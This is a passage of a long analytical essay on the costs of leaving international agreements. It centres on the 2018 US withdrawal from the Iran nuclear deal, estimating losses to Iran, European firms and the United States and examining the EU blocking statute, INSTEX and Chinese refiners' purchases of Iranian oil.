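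In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied exits from international organizations rather than treaties. They found that states withdrew 387 times between 1914 and 2022, or three to four times a year. The total is 488 if it includes cases in which the other members suspended a state. The Iran deal isn't counted, because von Borzyskowski and Vabulas included only bodies founded by treaty, with a secretariat and regular meetings.

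Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see most withdrawals as hard bargaining by governments that have failed to get their way inside the organization. States carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. In 2018, for example, the Trump administration announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, but it stayed after winning lower costs for the United States. States that do leave return in about half of all cases, though von Borzyskowski and Vabulas put the figure at 40% in a 2024 article. The United States has left UNESCO and returned twice since the 1980s. They say it returned in 2003 partly to gain support for the Iraq war, and in 2023 partly because it did not want China to set global standards in its absence. It is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

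These returns can support either view. A government that rejoins has presumably decided that even the most powerful state in the world loses something by staying out. But a state that can take its seat again after 20 years hasn't lost very much by leaving, and knowing this must make the next exit easier.

According to the brief, withdrawal damages a state's reputation as a reliable partner with both governments and markets. In an interview about their 2025 book, *Exit from International Organizations*, published as Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), the same researchers listed costs ranging from higher perceived political risk in international markets to a loss of influence. Perceived risk raises borrowing costs because investors want a higher return where they trust a government less. If lenders added a quarter of a percentage point to the rate on $10 billion of new debt, the borrower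 would pay another $25 million a year. Neither source distinguishes strong states from weak ones on this point. The United States borrows in a currency that most of the world's banks need, so it would probably feel the effect less than a country that borrows in a foreign currency.

Research on economic agreements suggests that how much a state loses by leaving depends heavily on what other agreements it can use. Bakaki and Böhmelt found in 2023 that states which leave economic organizations are less likely to conclude a bilateral trade agreement the following year. Peinhardt and Wellhausen found in 2016 that states which left investment treaties kept most of their legal protections, because other treaties overlapped with the ones they had left. A state with many overlapping agreements has less to lose from leaving any one of them, and powerful states tend to have many such agreements.

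### What happens to the agreement itself

Most international organizations seem to survive the departure of a powerful member. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, 136 of which died. On average, withdrawals had no detectable effect on an organization's survival. The risk of death in the following year was about five times as high when a founding member left, but organizations were more likely to survive when an economically powerful member left. If such a departure did cause collapse, the powerful member would lose the organization's benefits for good, but the prospect of collapse would also give it great leverage over the others.

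That last result is surprising and deserves some suspicion. A member counted as powerful if it was in the top 20% by economic output or among the three largest economies in the organization, so a middling country could qualify in a small regional body. The estimated risk of death after the roughly 100 withdrawals by such members is practically zero, which probably means that no organization died in the following year. But only 0.7% of organizations die in a typical year, so we would expect fewer than one death after 100 withdrawals anyway, with roughly an even chance of none. Results over longer periods were mostly similar. It is still safer to conclude that a powerful member's exit rarely kills an organization than that it helps the organization survive.

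Their case studies suggest two reasons why organizations last after a difficult partner leaves. Sometimes the remaining members unite, and the leaver loses its influence over what they do next. In other cases they reform the organization to win the leaver back and it returns, having gained by leaving. Powerful states' exits can also set off others. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states followed by 2017, including France, Belgium and Denmark. Those eight could hardly fault Britain for leaving, although the great majority of members stayed.

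*After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild 2021) covers only the United States, which makes it the closest match to the question of what a dominant state can do. It includes 115 cases from 1945 to 2020 in which the United States abandoned a multilateral organization or agreement, including cases where it stopped all funding or never ratified what it had signed. In 65% of cases, the institution maintained its membership, its members' commitment and its regular meetings over the following ten years. In the other 35%, at least one of these declined. Organizations held up in 80% of cases and agreements in 55%.

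Institutions were about 29 percentage points less likely to hold up if the problem could not be solved without the United States, or if the United States worked against them from outside. The Iran deal is one of his examples, since Washington put pressure on the remaining parties and Iran eventually stopped complying. (This is a working paper, which he described as work in progress, and he did not claim to have shown cause and effect.)

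This is a problem for the view that a state with a chokepoint can leave without losing anything. The power that protects it from retaliation also makes the agreement more likely to collapse once it has left. That hardly matters to a leader who, like Trump, thinks the others' restraint is nearly worthless. It matters more to a state that hopes to benefit from the others' restraint without restraining itself, because the more it pressures them, the sooner their restraint ends.

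### The withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum announcing plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN. If lost cooperation seriously harms powerful states that leave agreements, these withdrawals should be a good place to look for that harm.

The list is less drastic than its length makes it look. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas pointed out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations and that only a handful, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization, are on the list. Most of the other non-UN entries are forums, funds and programmes. A few entries, including the UN University, have no member states, so the United States has no membership in them to give up. The United States is not leaving the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council, or the World Bank, where it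 has the largest share of the votes.

The administration therefore seems to have left bodies where it had little to lose and stayed in the larger ones, where it had the most to lose. It may believe that leaving those would do it serious harm. So if little happens after these withdrawals, we will not learn much about what it would lose by leaving something more important.

Some small losses are already fairly clear. The Nation (2026) pointed out that the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the International Cotton Advisory Committee mainly supply market data that American producers use, and that an agreement on piracy in Asia shares information that reduces the burden on the US military. A larger loss would come if other governments cooperated less in other areas, but existing research is mixed on whether they will. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public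 follow?*, argues that global public support for international cooperation stays largely intact when the United States withdraws and that a cascade of further exits is unlikely. That would leave the United States more isolated than if others followed it out, as they followed Britain.

The World Health Organization, which the United States has also left, may be an early example of members carrying on without it. The remaining members went on to agree a pandemic treaty, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that such a broad and binding treaty would have been possible with the United States taking part. The United States lost its say over the text, but it may not have wanted such a treaty. The organization lost American money and expertise, so it isn't clear which side lost more.

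In a second study, Schmidt found that an exit speeds up reform of the treaty a state leaves but slows reform of similar treaties with comparable members, and that the slowing outweighs the gain. If this holds for 2026, the main damage may appear in similar agreements that the United States never left. That damage would affect all their members, so much of it would fall on states other than the United States.

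Nobody seems to have measured yet how much cooperation was lost after the exits of 2026. Most organizations make a state wait six months to a year before its withdrawal takes effect, so some of these exits may not yet be final, and a few may never happen. Schmidt needed seven years of ratifications after each exit. His article was published in 2023, but its data stop at 2010 because governments are often slow to register their treaties. A comparable estimate for the 2026 exits is unlikely before the mid-2030s.

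## Who bore the losses after the United States left the Iran deal

Iran suffered by far the largest financial losses after the United States left the deal. Its oil exports fell by more than four fifths in two years. It is hard to say how much of Iran's economic trouble the exit caused, because its economy had other problems and the pandemic arrived less than two years later. European companies gave up a market that was small for most of them. The United States lost some aircraft orders and little else that can be measured in money. It may also have lost cooperation, which will be hard to measure for years.

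### Oil exports

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the energy department's statistical agency, must report to Congress every year on Iran's exports. These figures come from its *Report on Iranian Petroleum and Petroleum Products Exports* (2025) and cover crude oil and condensate, a very light oil that comes up with natural gas.

| Year | Exports (thousand barrels a day) | Of which to China | Estimated revenue ($ billion) |
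|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,014 | 597 | 51 |
| 2019 | 704 | 303 | 11 |
| 2020 | 370 | 311 | 5 |
| 2021 | 846 | 706 | 19 |
| 2022 | 992 | 834 | 38 |
| 2023 | 1,327 | 1,189 | 42 |
| 2024 | 1,483 | 1,444 | 43 |

These figures are all estimates, because tankers carrying Iranian oil switch off their tracking signals, transfer cargo at sea and relabel it as coming from elsewhere. From 2020 on, the EIA assumes that cargoes with unknown destinations, or bound for Malaysia, Singapore or Vietnam, really went to China. Its previous edition, which also counted other petroleum liquids, put revenue higher, at $65 billion in 2018 and $16 billion in 2020, as Fox News reported, but it showed the same collapse.

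If Iran had kept exporting oil at its 2018 rate, it would have sold about 2.3 billion more barrels from 2019 to 2024, worth about $150 billion at $65 a barrel. Adding up how far each year's revenue fell below the $51 billion of 2018 gives almost the same total, $148 billion. Either estimate comes to about $25 billion a year, or nearly 6% of Iran's 2018 economy, which the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation put at $440 billion.

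This may be too high. The oil Iran didn't sell is still in the ground, and Iran can sell some of it later. Iran would also probably have had to cut production in 2020, when the pandemic reduced demand and the oil exporters' group OPEC and its partners limited their output. The EIA notes that Iran was exempt from those limits only because sanctions were already holding its production down.

But 2018 is a poor baseline, because buyers began to leave within months of the announcement. According to the energy research group EPRINC, exports had peaked at 2.8 million barrels a day before the exit. The EIA's revenue figures also don't account for discounts. EPRINC puts the discount from Brent, the international benchmark, at $2 to $4 a barrel, while press reports in September 2023 put it at $13 for light Iranian crude and $20 for heavy. On the volume exported in 2024, a $4 discount costs Iran about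 $2 billion a year and a $13 discount about $7 billion. Most of that money goes to Chinese refiners, who gained from the American exit as a result.

Iran's oil exports held up in 2025, although President Trump had revived his "maximum pressure" policy. Khatinoglu, writing for Iran International, cited tanker data showing that Iran sent China 1.38 million barrels a day that year, only 7% less than in 2024.

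### Output

Iran's economy grew by 13.4% in 2016, the first year of sanctions relief, and by 3.8% in 2017, according to World Bank figures in bne IntelliNews' *US sanctions to drive Iranian GDP to 4.5% contraction in 2019* (2019). The Bank estimated that the economy then shrank by 4.9% in 2018 and 8.7% in 2019, as bne IntelliNews later reported. The International Monetary Fund expected it to shrink by 9.5% in 2019, according to DW (2019).

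These early estimates are shaky. In June 2019 the World Bank had put the 2018 fall in GDP at only 1.9%. In October it forecast that the economy would shrink to 90% of its size two years earlier, according to bne IntelliNews' *Crunch year for Iran as World Bank forecasts 8.7% GDP contraction* (2019), but its two growth rates compound to about 87%. It seems to have since reduced its estimate of the worst year's fall, because the scale on its 2024 growth chart, which starts in 2017/18, goes no lower than −6%.

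Suppose that Iran would otherwise have kept growing at 3.8% a year. After two years its economy would have been 7.7% larger than in 2017. On the early estimates it was 13% smaller, which leaves it about 19% below where it would have been. If both falls were really half as deep, the gap is still about 13%. On an economy of $440 billion in 2017, this means a shortfall of roughly $60 billion to $90 billion a year by 2019. (This overlaps with the lost oil revenue, so the two should not be added together.)

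Iran's economy later returned to growth, expanding by 5.3% in 2023/24 and 3.7% in 2024/25, according to the World Bank's April 2026 country update, *Iran, Islamic Republic*. Unemployment fell to a record low of 7.6% in 2023/24. The Bank estimated that the economy shrank by 2.7% in the Iranian year that ended in March 2026, and the causes it lists include the fighting of June 2025, protests, water and electricity shortages, and the first weeks of the 2026 war. It is very hard to identify how much of that decline resulted from the US exit.

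### How much of this the exit caused

Iran's economy was doing badly before 2018. It shrank by an average of 0.1% a year during 2011–20, according to a World Bank report that the Financial Tribune reprinted. By 2020/21 output per person was back at its 2004/05 level, according to the Bank as quoted in the Iran Times (2022). The 2012 sanctions, low oil prices and bad policy also contributed to this decline, so the exit does not explain all of it.

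Laudati and Pesaran (2021), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*, separated the effects of sanctions from other causes by measuring how intense the sanctions were in each quarter. They counted articles on Iran sanctions in six leading newspapers and turned the counts into an index that peaks at 1 at the end of 2011. They estimated how Iranian growth moved with the index from 1989 to early 2020, controlling for growth in the rest of the world, oil prices and other factors.

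Their main estimate is that a rise from 0 to 1 on the index lowers growth by 3.1 percentage points a quarter in the long run. The median quarter scored 0.16, so sanctions in a typical quarter lowered growth by about 0.5 percentage points (3.1 × 0.16), or 2 points a year. They concluded that without sanctions Iran would have grown by 4–5% a year instead of 3%.

They did not publish a separate figure for the exit, but their numbers allow a rough estimate. The index averaged 0.14 from 2015 to early 2018, while the deal was being made and carried out, and 0.56 from the second quarter of 2018 to the third quarter of 2020. That rise of 0.42 implies a loss of about 5% a year (0.42 × 0.031 × 4), or 13% over two and a half years, close to the lower estimate above. The standard error of 0.013 is large, so the yearly loss could be anywhere from about 1% to over 9%. The calculation also assumes that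 each equal rise in the index causes the same loss.

This method can't completely separate the effects of mismanagement from those of sanctions. Sanctions encourage smuggling and favouritism, for example by creating a gap between official and market exchange rates that insiders can exploit. Laudati and Pesaran could not distinguish these distortions from those Iran would have had anyway. They also found that sudden changes in sanctions explained only about 5% of the unpredictable variation in growth, while domestic shocks explained most of it.

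Several other economists use the synthetic control method, which compares Iran with a weighted average of other countries. The Economic Research Forum, a network of economists who study the Middle East, describes one such study by Farzanegan and Habibi. They used countries that had avoided major sanctions and conflicts, and chose weights so that the average matched the size of Iran's middle class from 1996 to 2011. They treated any gap that opened after 2012 as the effect of sanctions. By this estimate, sanctions reduced the middle class's share of Iran's population by about 17 percentage points, according to the University of Marburg's *New Publication on VoxDev* (2025).

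Zamani (2024) used the same method in *Does The Trillion-Dollar Cost of Sanctions Matter for Iranian Economic Development?* and estimated the cost of sanctions at $1.2 trillion from 2011 to 2022, including about $450 billion in Trump's first term and $250 billion in the first two years of Biden's. Zamani received funding from Iran's Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses that would like the sanctions to end.

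The $700 billion for those six years overstates the cost of the exit because it includes 2017, when the deal was still in force, and damage from the 2012 sanctions. *Who is afraid of sanctions?*, which also uses a synthetic Iran, found that the 2012 sanctions had reduced output by 19.1% after four years and that the economy had not fully recovered after they were lifted. Zamani's yearly loss per person averaged $1,050 under Obama, $1,316 under Trump and $1,428 under Biden. If we count only the increase over the Obama years, the exit cost about $150 billion from 2017 to 2022. But the gap might have closed without the exit, so the true figure is probably higher than $150 billion and well below $700 billion.

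Laudati and Pesaran criticise the use of synthetic control for Iran, because the country has had no period without sanctions to match and because the choice of comparison countries can change the result. The method also attributes the whole gap between Iran and the comparison to sanctions, including any part caused by bad policy after the starting date.

The effects of the pandemic are easier to separate from those of sanctions. Laudati and Pesaran's growth estimates stop in the first quarter of 2020, and the two years of steepest decline came before Covid. The two shocks also hit different parts of the economy. The World Bank (2020) reported that output outside the oil sector grew by 1.1% in the year before the pandemic, even though the economy as a whole was shrinking, partly because the weak currency made Iranian goods cheaper. The pandemic then did most of its damage outside the oil sector,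 where Eurasia Group, a consultancy, counted 1.5 million people out of work by mid-2020. The pandemic caused most of that unemployment, but sanctions probably weakened Iran's response because the country could not borrow on international markets or draw on emergency lending.

### Prices and medicines

Iran's inflation rose from about 10% in mid-2018 to about 52% in April 2019. Over roughly the same period, the rial lost more than half its value against the dollar on the unofficial market. Laudati and Pesaran estimated that a 1% fall in the rial raises prices by about 0.16% within the quarter, and that about two thirds of each quarter's inflation carries over into later quarters. By these estimates, a doubling in the price of the dollar would raise prices by about 11% within the quarter and by about 35–40% eventually, which would account for most of the surge.

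Researchers thought that tighter sanctions directly caused the 2018 currency crisis. But they also found that inflation had averaged about 18% a year since 1989, and 14.5% even under President Khatami, who faced few sanctions. Iran's long-term inflation therefore has mostly domestic causes, while the jump in 2018–19 is probably mostly due to the US exit. Inflation fell below 30% in late 2019, but was back above 40% in 2023/24.

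The sanctions exempted medicines, but Iran still had shortages. It makes about 96% of its medicines by volume, but imports account for about 40% of the market's value and its factories need foreign ingredients. *Assessment of the Effects of Economic Sanctions on Iranians' Right to Health*, a review of many studies, found that medicines became scarce after 2012 because companies had trouble with licences, payment and shipping. *Addressing the impact of economic sanctions on Iranian drug shortages* reports that these shortages were still unresolved when the deal took effect in January 2016. Laudati and Pesaran cite reports that good medicines were becoming harder to find before Covid, but they left health out of their analysis because the available data do not go back far enough. So the exit probably prolonged and worsened an existing shortage, but the number of people it harmed is unknown.

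### Whether Iran had much to lose

The best objection to large estimates of Iran's loss is that the deal had disappointed Iran before the United States left. Unemployment rose from 10.6% in 2014 to 13.1% in 2017. The economy grew 13.4% in 2016, but largely because oil exports recovered, which could only happen once. Laudati and Pesaran judged that the deal had limited benefits because foreign banks worried about the remaining US sanctions, money laundering and the weakness of Iranian banks.

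Some of Iran's losses were its own fault. Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy (2018) pointed out that Iran signed only two oil and gas deals with foreign companies in almost two and a half years, although it could have signed a dozen or more in a single year, as Iraq did in 2009. Its contract terms were unattractive, and insiders tied to the Revolutionary Guards wanted to keep their privileges. Delays at two oil projects alone were already costing Iran at least $6 billion a year in exports before the United States left in 2018, so the exit can't have caused that loss.

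But fear of an American exit also helped keep investors away. According to *Europe and Iran* (Adebahr 2018), Trump's election in November 2016 was the first thing to dampen European enthusiasm, and uncertainty about whether he would abandon the deal made companies more cautious. In October 2017 he refused to certify that Iran was complying, which made banks warier still. The disappointing results of 2017 were therefore partly early losses from the exit, and using that year as the baseline understates the total.

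The objection is much stronger for investment than for oil. Iran never received most of the factories and gas fields it had hoped for, so the exit took away only a chance of getting them. But Iran did sell oil, and the EIA estimated its net oil revenue at $36 billion in 2016, as Eurasia Review's *Iran Energy Profile* reported. It earned about $51 billion in 2018, even though sanctions applied for part of that year. The $150 billion of lost oil revenue therefore does not depend on unkept promises.

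### European companies

The European Union's trade with Iran was worth €24 billion in 2017, by Knudsen's figure, and fell to about €5 billion by 2019. If companies had been earning 10% on the €19 billion difference, they lost about €1.9 billion a year, or roughly 0.01% of the EU's economy of about €15 trillion.

Abdelal and Bros wrote in *The End of Transatlanticism?* that numerous companies had to leave Iran and lost many long-term investments, but they gave no overall figure. The figures from individual companies were mostly small. Total had spent less than €40 million on its gas project. When the French carmaker PSA began to withdraw in June 2018, it said Iran brought in less than 1% of its revenue, even though it had sold hundreds of thousands of cars there the year before. Renault, the German engineering company Siemens and the Danish shipping line Maersk also stopped or wound down their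 Iranian business.

Airbus had the largest contract, for about 100 aircraft with a list price of around $20 billion, and delivered only three. Airlines pay much less than list price. If Iran had paid half and Airbus had made a 10% profit, Airbus would have lost about $1 billion in profit, or less if it sold the same aircraft to other buyers.

Abdelal and Bros also mention American fines on European banks, such as $329.5 million for Crédit Agricole and $258 million for Deutsche Bank. These fines don't count as losses from the American exit, because they punished conduct from before the deal.

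Some costs fell on countries that had never joined the deal. India bought $8.9 billion of Iranian oil in 2017–18, about a tenth of its oil imports, and had to find other suppliers once its waiver from American sanctions ended. It lost only the difference in price and terms, probably a small fraction of that sum.

### What the United States lost up to 2025

Boeing is the clearest American loser. It had agreed to sell 110 aircraft to two Iranian airlines, with a list price of about $20 billion, and had delivered none. Under the same assumptions as for Airbus, Boeing lost about $1 billion in profit. Even the full list price is only about 0.1% of one year's American output.

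The exit had a small effect on oil prices at first. Oil rose from $77.60 a barrel on 9 May 2018 to $78.34 on 27 May, or about 1%, according to the Observer Research Foundation. Traders had expected the exit, so some of the increase probably came earlier, and other events also moved the price. In October the EIA warned that the return of sanctions made its forecasts for oil and gasoline prices more uncertain. If the exit had raised the price of oil by 74 cents a barrel for a whole year, Americans, who use about 20 million barrels a day, would have paid about $5.4 billion more, but most of this would have gone to American oil producers.

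The US government does not seem to publish what it spends on enforcing its Iran sanctions. If it spent $100 million a year, which is probably an overestimate because the Treasury's sanctions office runs dozens of programmes, the total from mid-2018 to the end of 2025 would be about $750 million. The 2014 BNP Paribas settlement alone brought in about 12 times as much, though for conduct before the deal.

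The diplomatic friction cannot be measured in money. Abdelal and Bros describe a public rebuke from Europe's political and business elites and a debate about how to protect European economic sovereignty. They also say these disagreements began before Trump, so the exit made them worse. The friction had at least one concrete result, the United States' defeat in the Security Council in 2020.

### The ledger filled in

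| Who lost | What | Rough size | Compared with the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Oil revenue, 2019–2024 | $150 billion | Nearly 6% a year |
| Iran | Output by 2019 (overlaps with oil) | $60–90 billion a year | 13–19% below trend |
| Iran | Prices and medicines | Inflation from 10% to 52%; medicines unknown | – |
| European firms | Profit on lost trade | Perhaps €1.9 billion a year | About 0.01% |
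| Airbus | Aircraft orders | $20 billion at list price; perhaps $1 billion in profit | Under 0.01%, once |
| United States | Boeing's aircraft orders | $20 billion at list price; perhaps $1 billion in profit | Under 0.01%, once |
| United States | Dearer oil | Perhaps $5 billion a year to consumers, mostly returned to producers | About 0.03% before that return |
| United States | Enforcement | Perhaps $0.75 billion in all | Under 0.001% a year |
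| United States | Friction with allies; nuclear limits after 2019 | No price | – |

Counting only the items in the table that have a price, leaving cost the United States almost nothing. Iran's loss was at least 20 times as large in dollars, and hundreds of times as large as a share of the economy. This would still be true if every American entry were several times too low or Iran's losses were half as large. The figures for Europe and Boeing rest on my guesses about profit margins, but the gap remains wide if I use list prices and full trade value instead.

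Losses without a monetary value are harder to compare. In Iran, people went without medicines and many women probably lost their jobs. Laudati and Pesaran found that sanctions reduced women's participation in the labour force far more than men's, although the decline they document in women's participation, from 19.5% in 2005 to 13.4% in 2014, came before the US exit.

The United States' largest loss without a dollar figure is the limits on Iran's nuclear work, which Iran began to exceed in July 2019. For this loss to equal Iran's lost oil revenue in dollars, the limits would need to have been worth about $25 billion a year to the United States, or a little over 0.1% of its output. That is plausible to anyone who thinks the limits were keeping Iran from a bomb. For it to equal Iran's loss as a share of the economy, they would need to have been worth more than $1 trillion a year, which is hard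 to believe unless losing them led to a major war.

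## Whether Europe and China could trade around US sanctions

After the United States left the Iran deal, the remaining parties could reduce the harm to Iran by trading in ways that American sanctions could not reach. European governments tried this with a law, a loan mandate and a new company, and their trade with Iran collapsed anyway. China did much less in public, but by 2024 it was buying more than twice as much Iranian oil as in 2018. The difference matters because a state that controls a chokepoint can leave an agreement with little loss only while the other parties can't get around the chokepoint.

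The loan mandate achieved the least. It allowed the European Investment Bank to finance activities in Iran, according to *Updated Blocking Statute in support of Iran nuclear deal enters into force* (2018), a release from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). It did not require the bank to do so, and the bank declined.

### A law against obeying American law

The EU's extension of the blocking statute took effect on 7 August 2018, the day the first American sanctions returned. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers* (2018), the statute forbids EU companies to comply with the listed sanctions, cancels the effect in the EU of foreign court rulings based on them, and lets companies sue anyone who caused them losses by applying the sanctions. A company that would suffer serious harm by ignoring the sanctions can ask the Commission for permission to comply. Each member state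 sets and enforces its own penalties.

This left a company that traded with both Iran and the United States under two contradictory laws. Suppose it makes a yearly profit of €200 million in the United States and €2 million in Iran, and that an American penalty would cost it one year's American profit. Without the statute, it should leave Iran if it thinks the chance of a penalty is above 1%. In Germany, the maximum fine for breaking the statute is €500,000. Even if the company were certain to be fined that much for leaving, the threshold would rise only to 1.25%. If the chance of an American penalty were 50%, the fine would have to be about €98 million to make the company stay.

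The EU's highest court had to decide how strictly to apply the statute in a telecoms dispute. Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Germany, bought its phone and internet services from Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. When the United States put the bank back on its blacklist in 2018, Telekom ended all the contracts early, without giving a reason or asking the Commission for permission. The bank could not run its German branch without those services, so it sued. A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep providing them until the normal notice period ended, and a higher court then asked the EU court for guidance.

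The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021) partly favoured the bank. The ban on complying with American sanctions applies even without an order from American officials, and a blacklisted customer can rely on it in an ordinary civil suit. A company may still end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was obeying American sanctions, it has to prove that it was not. The court put the burden of proof on the company because the customer can hardly find out the company's internal reasons.

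It then added that a national court may cancel the termination only if this would not cause the company disproportionate losses. The national court must weigh the purpose of the statute against the likelihood and size of those losses, and may hold it against the company that it never asked for permission.

This limit excuses the companies most afraid of the American threat. The company in the example could point to €200 million of American profit against €2 million from Iran. The press-maker from Lyon sells nothing in America, so it has no such excuse, but it did not need one. Its problem was that its bank refused to handle the payment, and the bank can plead disproportionate loss because it has an American branch.

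Later cases seem to have gone much the same way. Tehran Bureau's *The EU's Iran-focused sanctions policy is dead in the water* reports that German courts accepted even speculative exposure to American penalties as an excuse, and that Dutch prosecutors dropped a case against a company that had told the US authorities about its own Iranian exports. The article relies heavily on unnamed lawyers and diplomats, none of whom spoke well of the statute. In 2025 a Frankfurt court awarded damages to an Iranian-German customer whose bank had closed his accounts, but refused to order the bank to reopen them. The statute therefore cost some European companies money in private lawsuits, but it didn't keep many of them trading with Iran.

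Europe's attempt to trade with Iran despite US sanctions is now over. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. *The EU and UK Act to Implement the Iran Sanctions "Snapback"* (Woodhouse, Davis and Laderach, 2025) reports that the EU and the United Kingdom then began to bring back their own sanctions. The EU's blocking statute remains in force, although the EU has again banned most of the trade it protects.

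### How INSTEX worked

INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, was meant to let traders get paid even if no bank would move money between Europe and Iran. This is possible as long as goods move in both directions.

Suppose a German company sells €1 million of medical equipment to an Iranian hospital, and a French importer buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian exporter. Normally the hospital would send euros to Germany and the French importer would send euros to Iran, which requires banks willing to make two cross-border transfers. With INSTEX, the debts are settled in four steps:

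1. The French importer pays its €1 million to INSTEX, in Europe.
2. INSTEX pays the €1 million to the German company.
3. The hospital pays the same value in rials to INSTEX's Iranian counterpart, the Special Trade and Finance Instrument (STFI).
4. STFI pays the rials to the pistachio exporter.

Everyone is paid in their own currency, and no money crosses a border. INSTEX and STFI only have to tell each other who has paid.

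INSTEX can pay European exporters only from what European importers have paid in, so it can pay out little if Europeans buy little from Iran. Before the US exit, Iranian oil sales kept trade between Europe and Iran roughly in balance. The invented figures below illustrate what happened when those sales stopped.

| € billion a year | With oil | Without oil |
|---|---|---|
| European sales to Iran | 5.0 | 5.0 |
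| European purchases of Iranian oil | 4.5 | 0 |
| European purchases of other Iranian goods | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sales that INSTEX can settle | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Sales that nobody can pay for | 0 | 4.5 |

Without oil, nine tenths of the trade has no matching payment. Rials from Iranian importers pile up at STFI in Tehran because there are few exporters to pay. If European governments had lent INSTEX the missing €4.5 billion each year, they would in effect have been lending it to Iran, which would have owed €13.5 billion after three years and had no oil sales to Europe from which to repay it.

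Italy and Greece had American waivers to go on buying Iranian oil, but these ended in May 2019, four months after INSTEX opened.

### One transaction in four years

In August 2018 the EU's foreign policy chief and the French, German and British foreign ministers promised to preserve both payment channels with Iran and its exports of oil and gas. That promise led the three governments to set up INSTEX in January 2019. According to Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, INSTEX's planned scope then shrank from a range of trade that included oil to only humanitarian goods (food, medicine and medical products), which American sanctions already exempted. Iran could offer carpets and a few farm products, such as pistachios, in return.

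Even so, DW reported that the US Treasury wrote to the company's president in May 2019, warning that trade that breached US sanctions could lead to exclusion from the American financial system. The company's first managing director also left over concerns about his association with a scheme that American officials had called sanctions-busting. Seven more European governments later became shareholders and put in new money.

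INSTEX completed its first transaction in March 2020, a sale of about €500,000 of blood treatment medication. That equalled less than 15 minutes of the EU's trade with Iran in 2017, which had totalled more than €20 billion. INSTEX never completed a second transaction. From 2021 it tried to get a French banking licence so that it could process payments itself, but that plan stopped in early 2022. Its shareholders voted to dissolve it on 9 March 2023.

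The European governments and Iran blamed each other for INSTEX's failure. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023) describes strong and sustained demand from European exporters, and accuses Iran of agreeing to a single transaction and then deliberately blocking every other proposal for political reasons. In the Financial Tribune's *Europe's Lack of Will Behind INSTEX Failure*, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman replied that the governments had never put funds or long-term credit into the company. He added that Iran had never relied on it, which lends some support to the European complaint that Iran made little effort to use it.

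Outside analysts mostly leaned towards Iran's side of the argument. Sascha Lohmann of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs thought the slow start showed that senior politicians were not really behind the project. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations saw a political gesture rather than a serious economic initiative. The most detailed account, Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, describes finance ministries and central banks that were reluctant to blunt American sanctions, junior officials who knew little about trade, and governments that never worked out how to replace the euros that oil sales would have brought in. It puts most of the blame on Europe, although it also argues that Iran never appreciated what Europe was attempting. Its author co-wrote the first public proposal for such a company, so he may be inclined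 to think that better management would have saved it.

These accounts are largely compatible. Iranian obstruction could explain why INSTEX handled one sale instead of 50, but not why Iran got so little from Europe overall. Even small exports of pistachios and carpets would have paid for some medicine. But if Iran had approved every proposal, INSTEX would still have replaced only a small part of the lost trade, because it was limited to humanitarian goods, with no oil and no credit. Iran seems to have understood this early. In January 2020 an INSTEX source told DW that the Iranians doubted whether any trade would follow the first transaction and wanted assurance that it was more than a test.

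Expanding trade through INSTEX would have meant openly breaking American sanctions, which would have exposed the company, its directors and its customers to penalties. INSTEX removed the need for a bank transfer, but a carmaker that used it would still have been selling cars to Iran, and the United States could have punished the carmaker as easily as before.

### How China kept buying

China partly complied with the sanctions at first. Its total trade with Iran fell by 30–40% between mid-2018 and mid-2019, according to Clingendael's reading of official data, and its oil purchases roughly halved from 2018 to 2019. It kept buying a minimum amount of oil, partly through Malaysia so that it could deny the purchases, and the trade then grew. In 2025 China bought 1.38 million barrels a day, more than 80% of the oil that Iran shipped and about 13% of China's seaborne oil imports, according to figures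 from the tracking firm Kpler in Hydrocarbon Processing's *China's heavy reliance on Iranian oil imports* (2026).

The Chinese buyers of Iranian oil are mostly small private refineries, known as teapots, in and around the coastal province of Shandong. They developed decades ago around a local oilfield and now process roughly a fifth of the oil China consumes. The energy scholar Erica Downs, quoted in *The shadowy network of Chinese oil refineries funding Iran* (McCarthy, Rebane and colleagues, 2026), says the refineries have thin margins and survive on discounted Iranian, Russian and Venezuelan crude. China's three big state oil companies have extensive ties to Western banks and stay away from Iranian oil.

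The teapots sell their fuel in China, borrow in China and have little use for dollars. They pay for the oil in yuan or cryptocurrency, according to a New York Times report relayed by 信報財經新聞 (2026), the Hong Kong Economic Journal. The oil often changes ships off Malaysia, and some of it probably arrives labelled as Indonesian. The Center on Global Energy Policy noted that China's recorded imports from Indonesia rose 98-fold in 2025 and thought relabelled Iranian crude was the likely reason.

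The same calculation that made Total leave Iran explains why these refineries keep buying Iranian oil. Suppose a refinery buys 50,000 barrels a day at $70 each. A discount of $10 a barrel on Iranian oil would save it about $180 million a year. If being blacklisted by the United States would cost it 5% of its crude spending, or $64 million a year, through lost customers and awkward logistics, it should keep buying even if it is certain to be blacklisted. With a discount of only $2, it would save $37 million a year and should stop buying once it thinks the chance of being blacklisted is above 57%.

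Total stood to lose billions of dollars, so even an 8% risk of US sanctions would have been enough to make it leave. A blacklisted refinery is harder to deter because it has already lost most of what the United States can take from it.

The discount moves with American policy, and so the teapots' gain does too.

| When | Iranian crude compared with Brent | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
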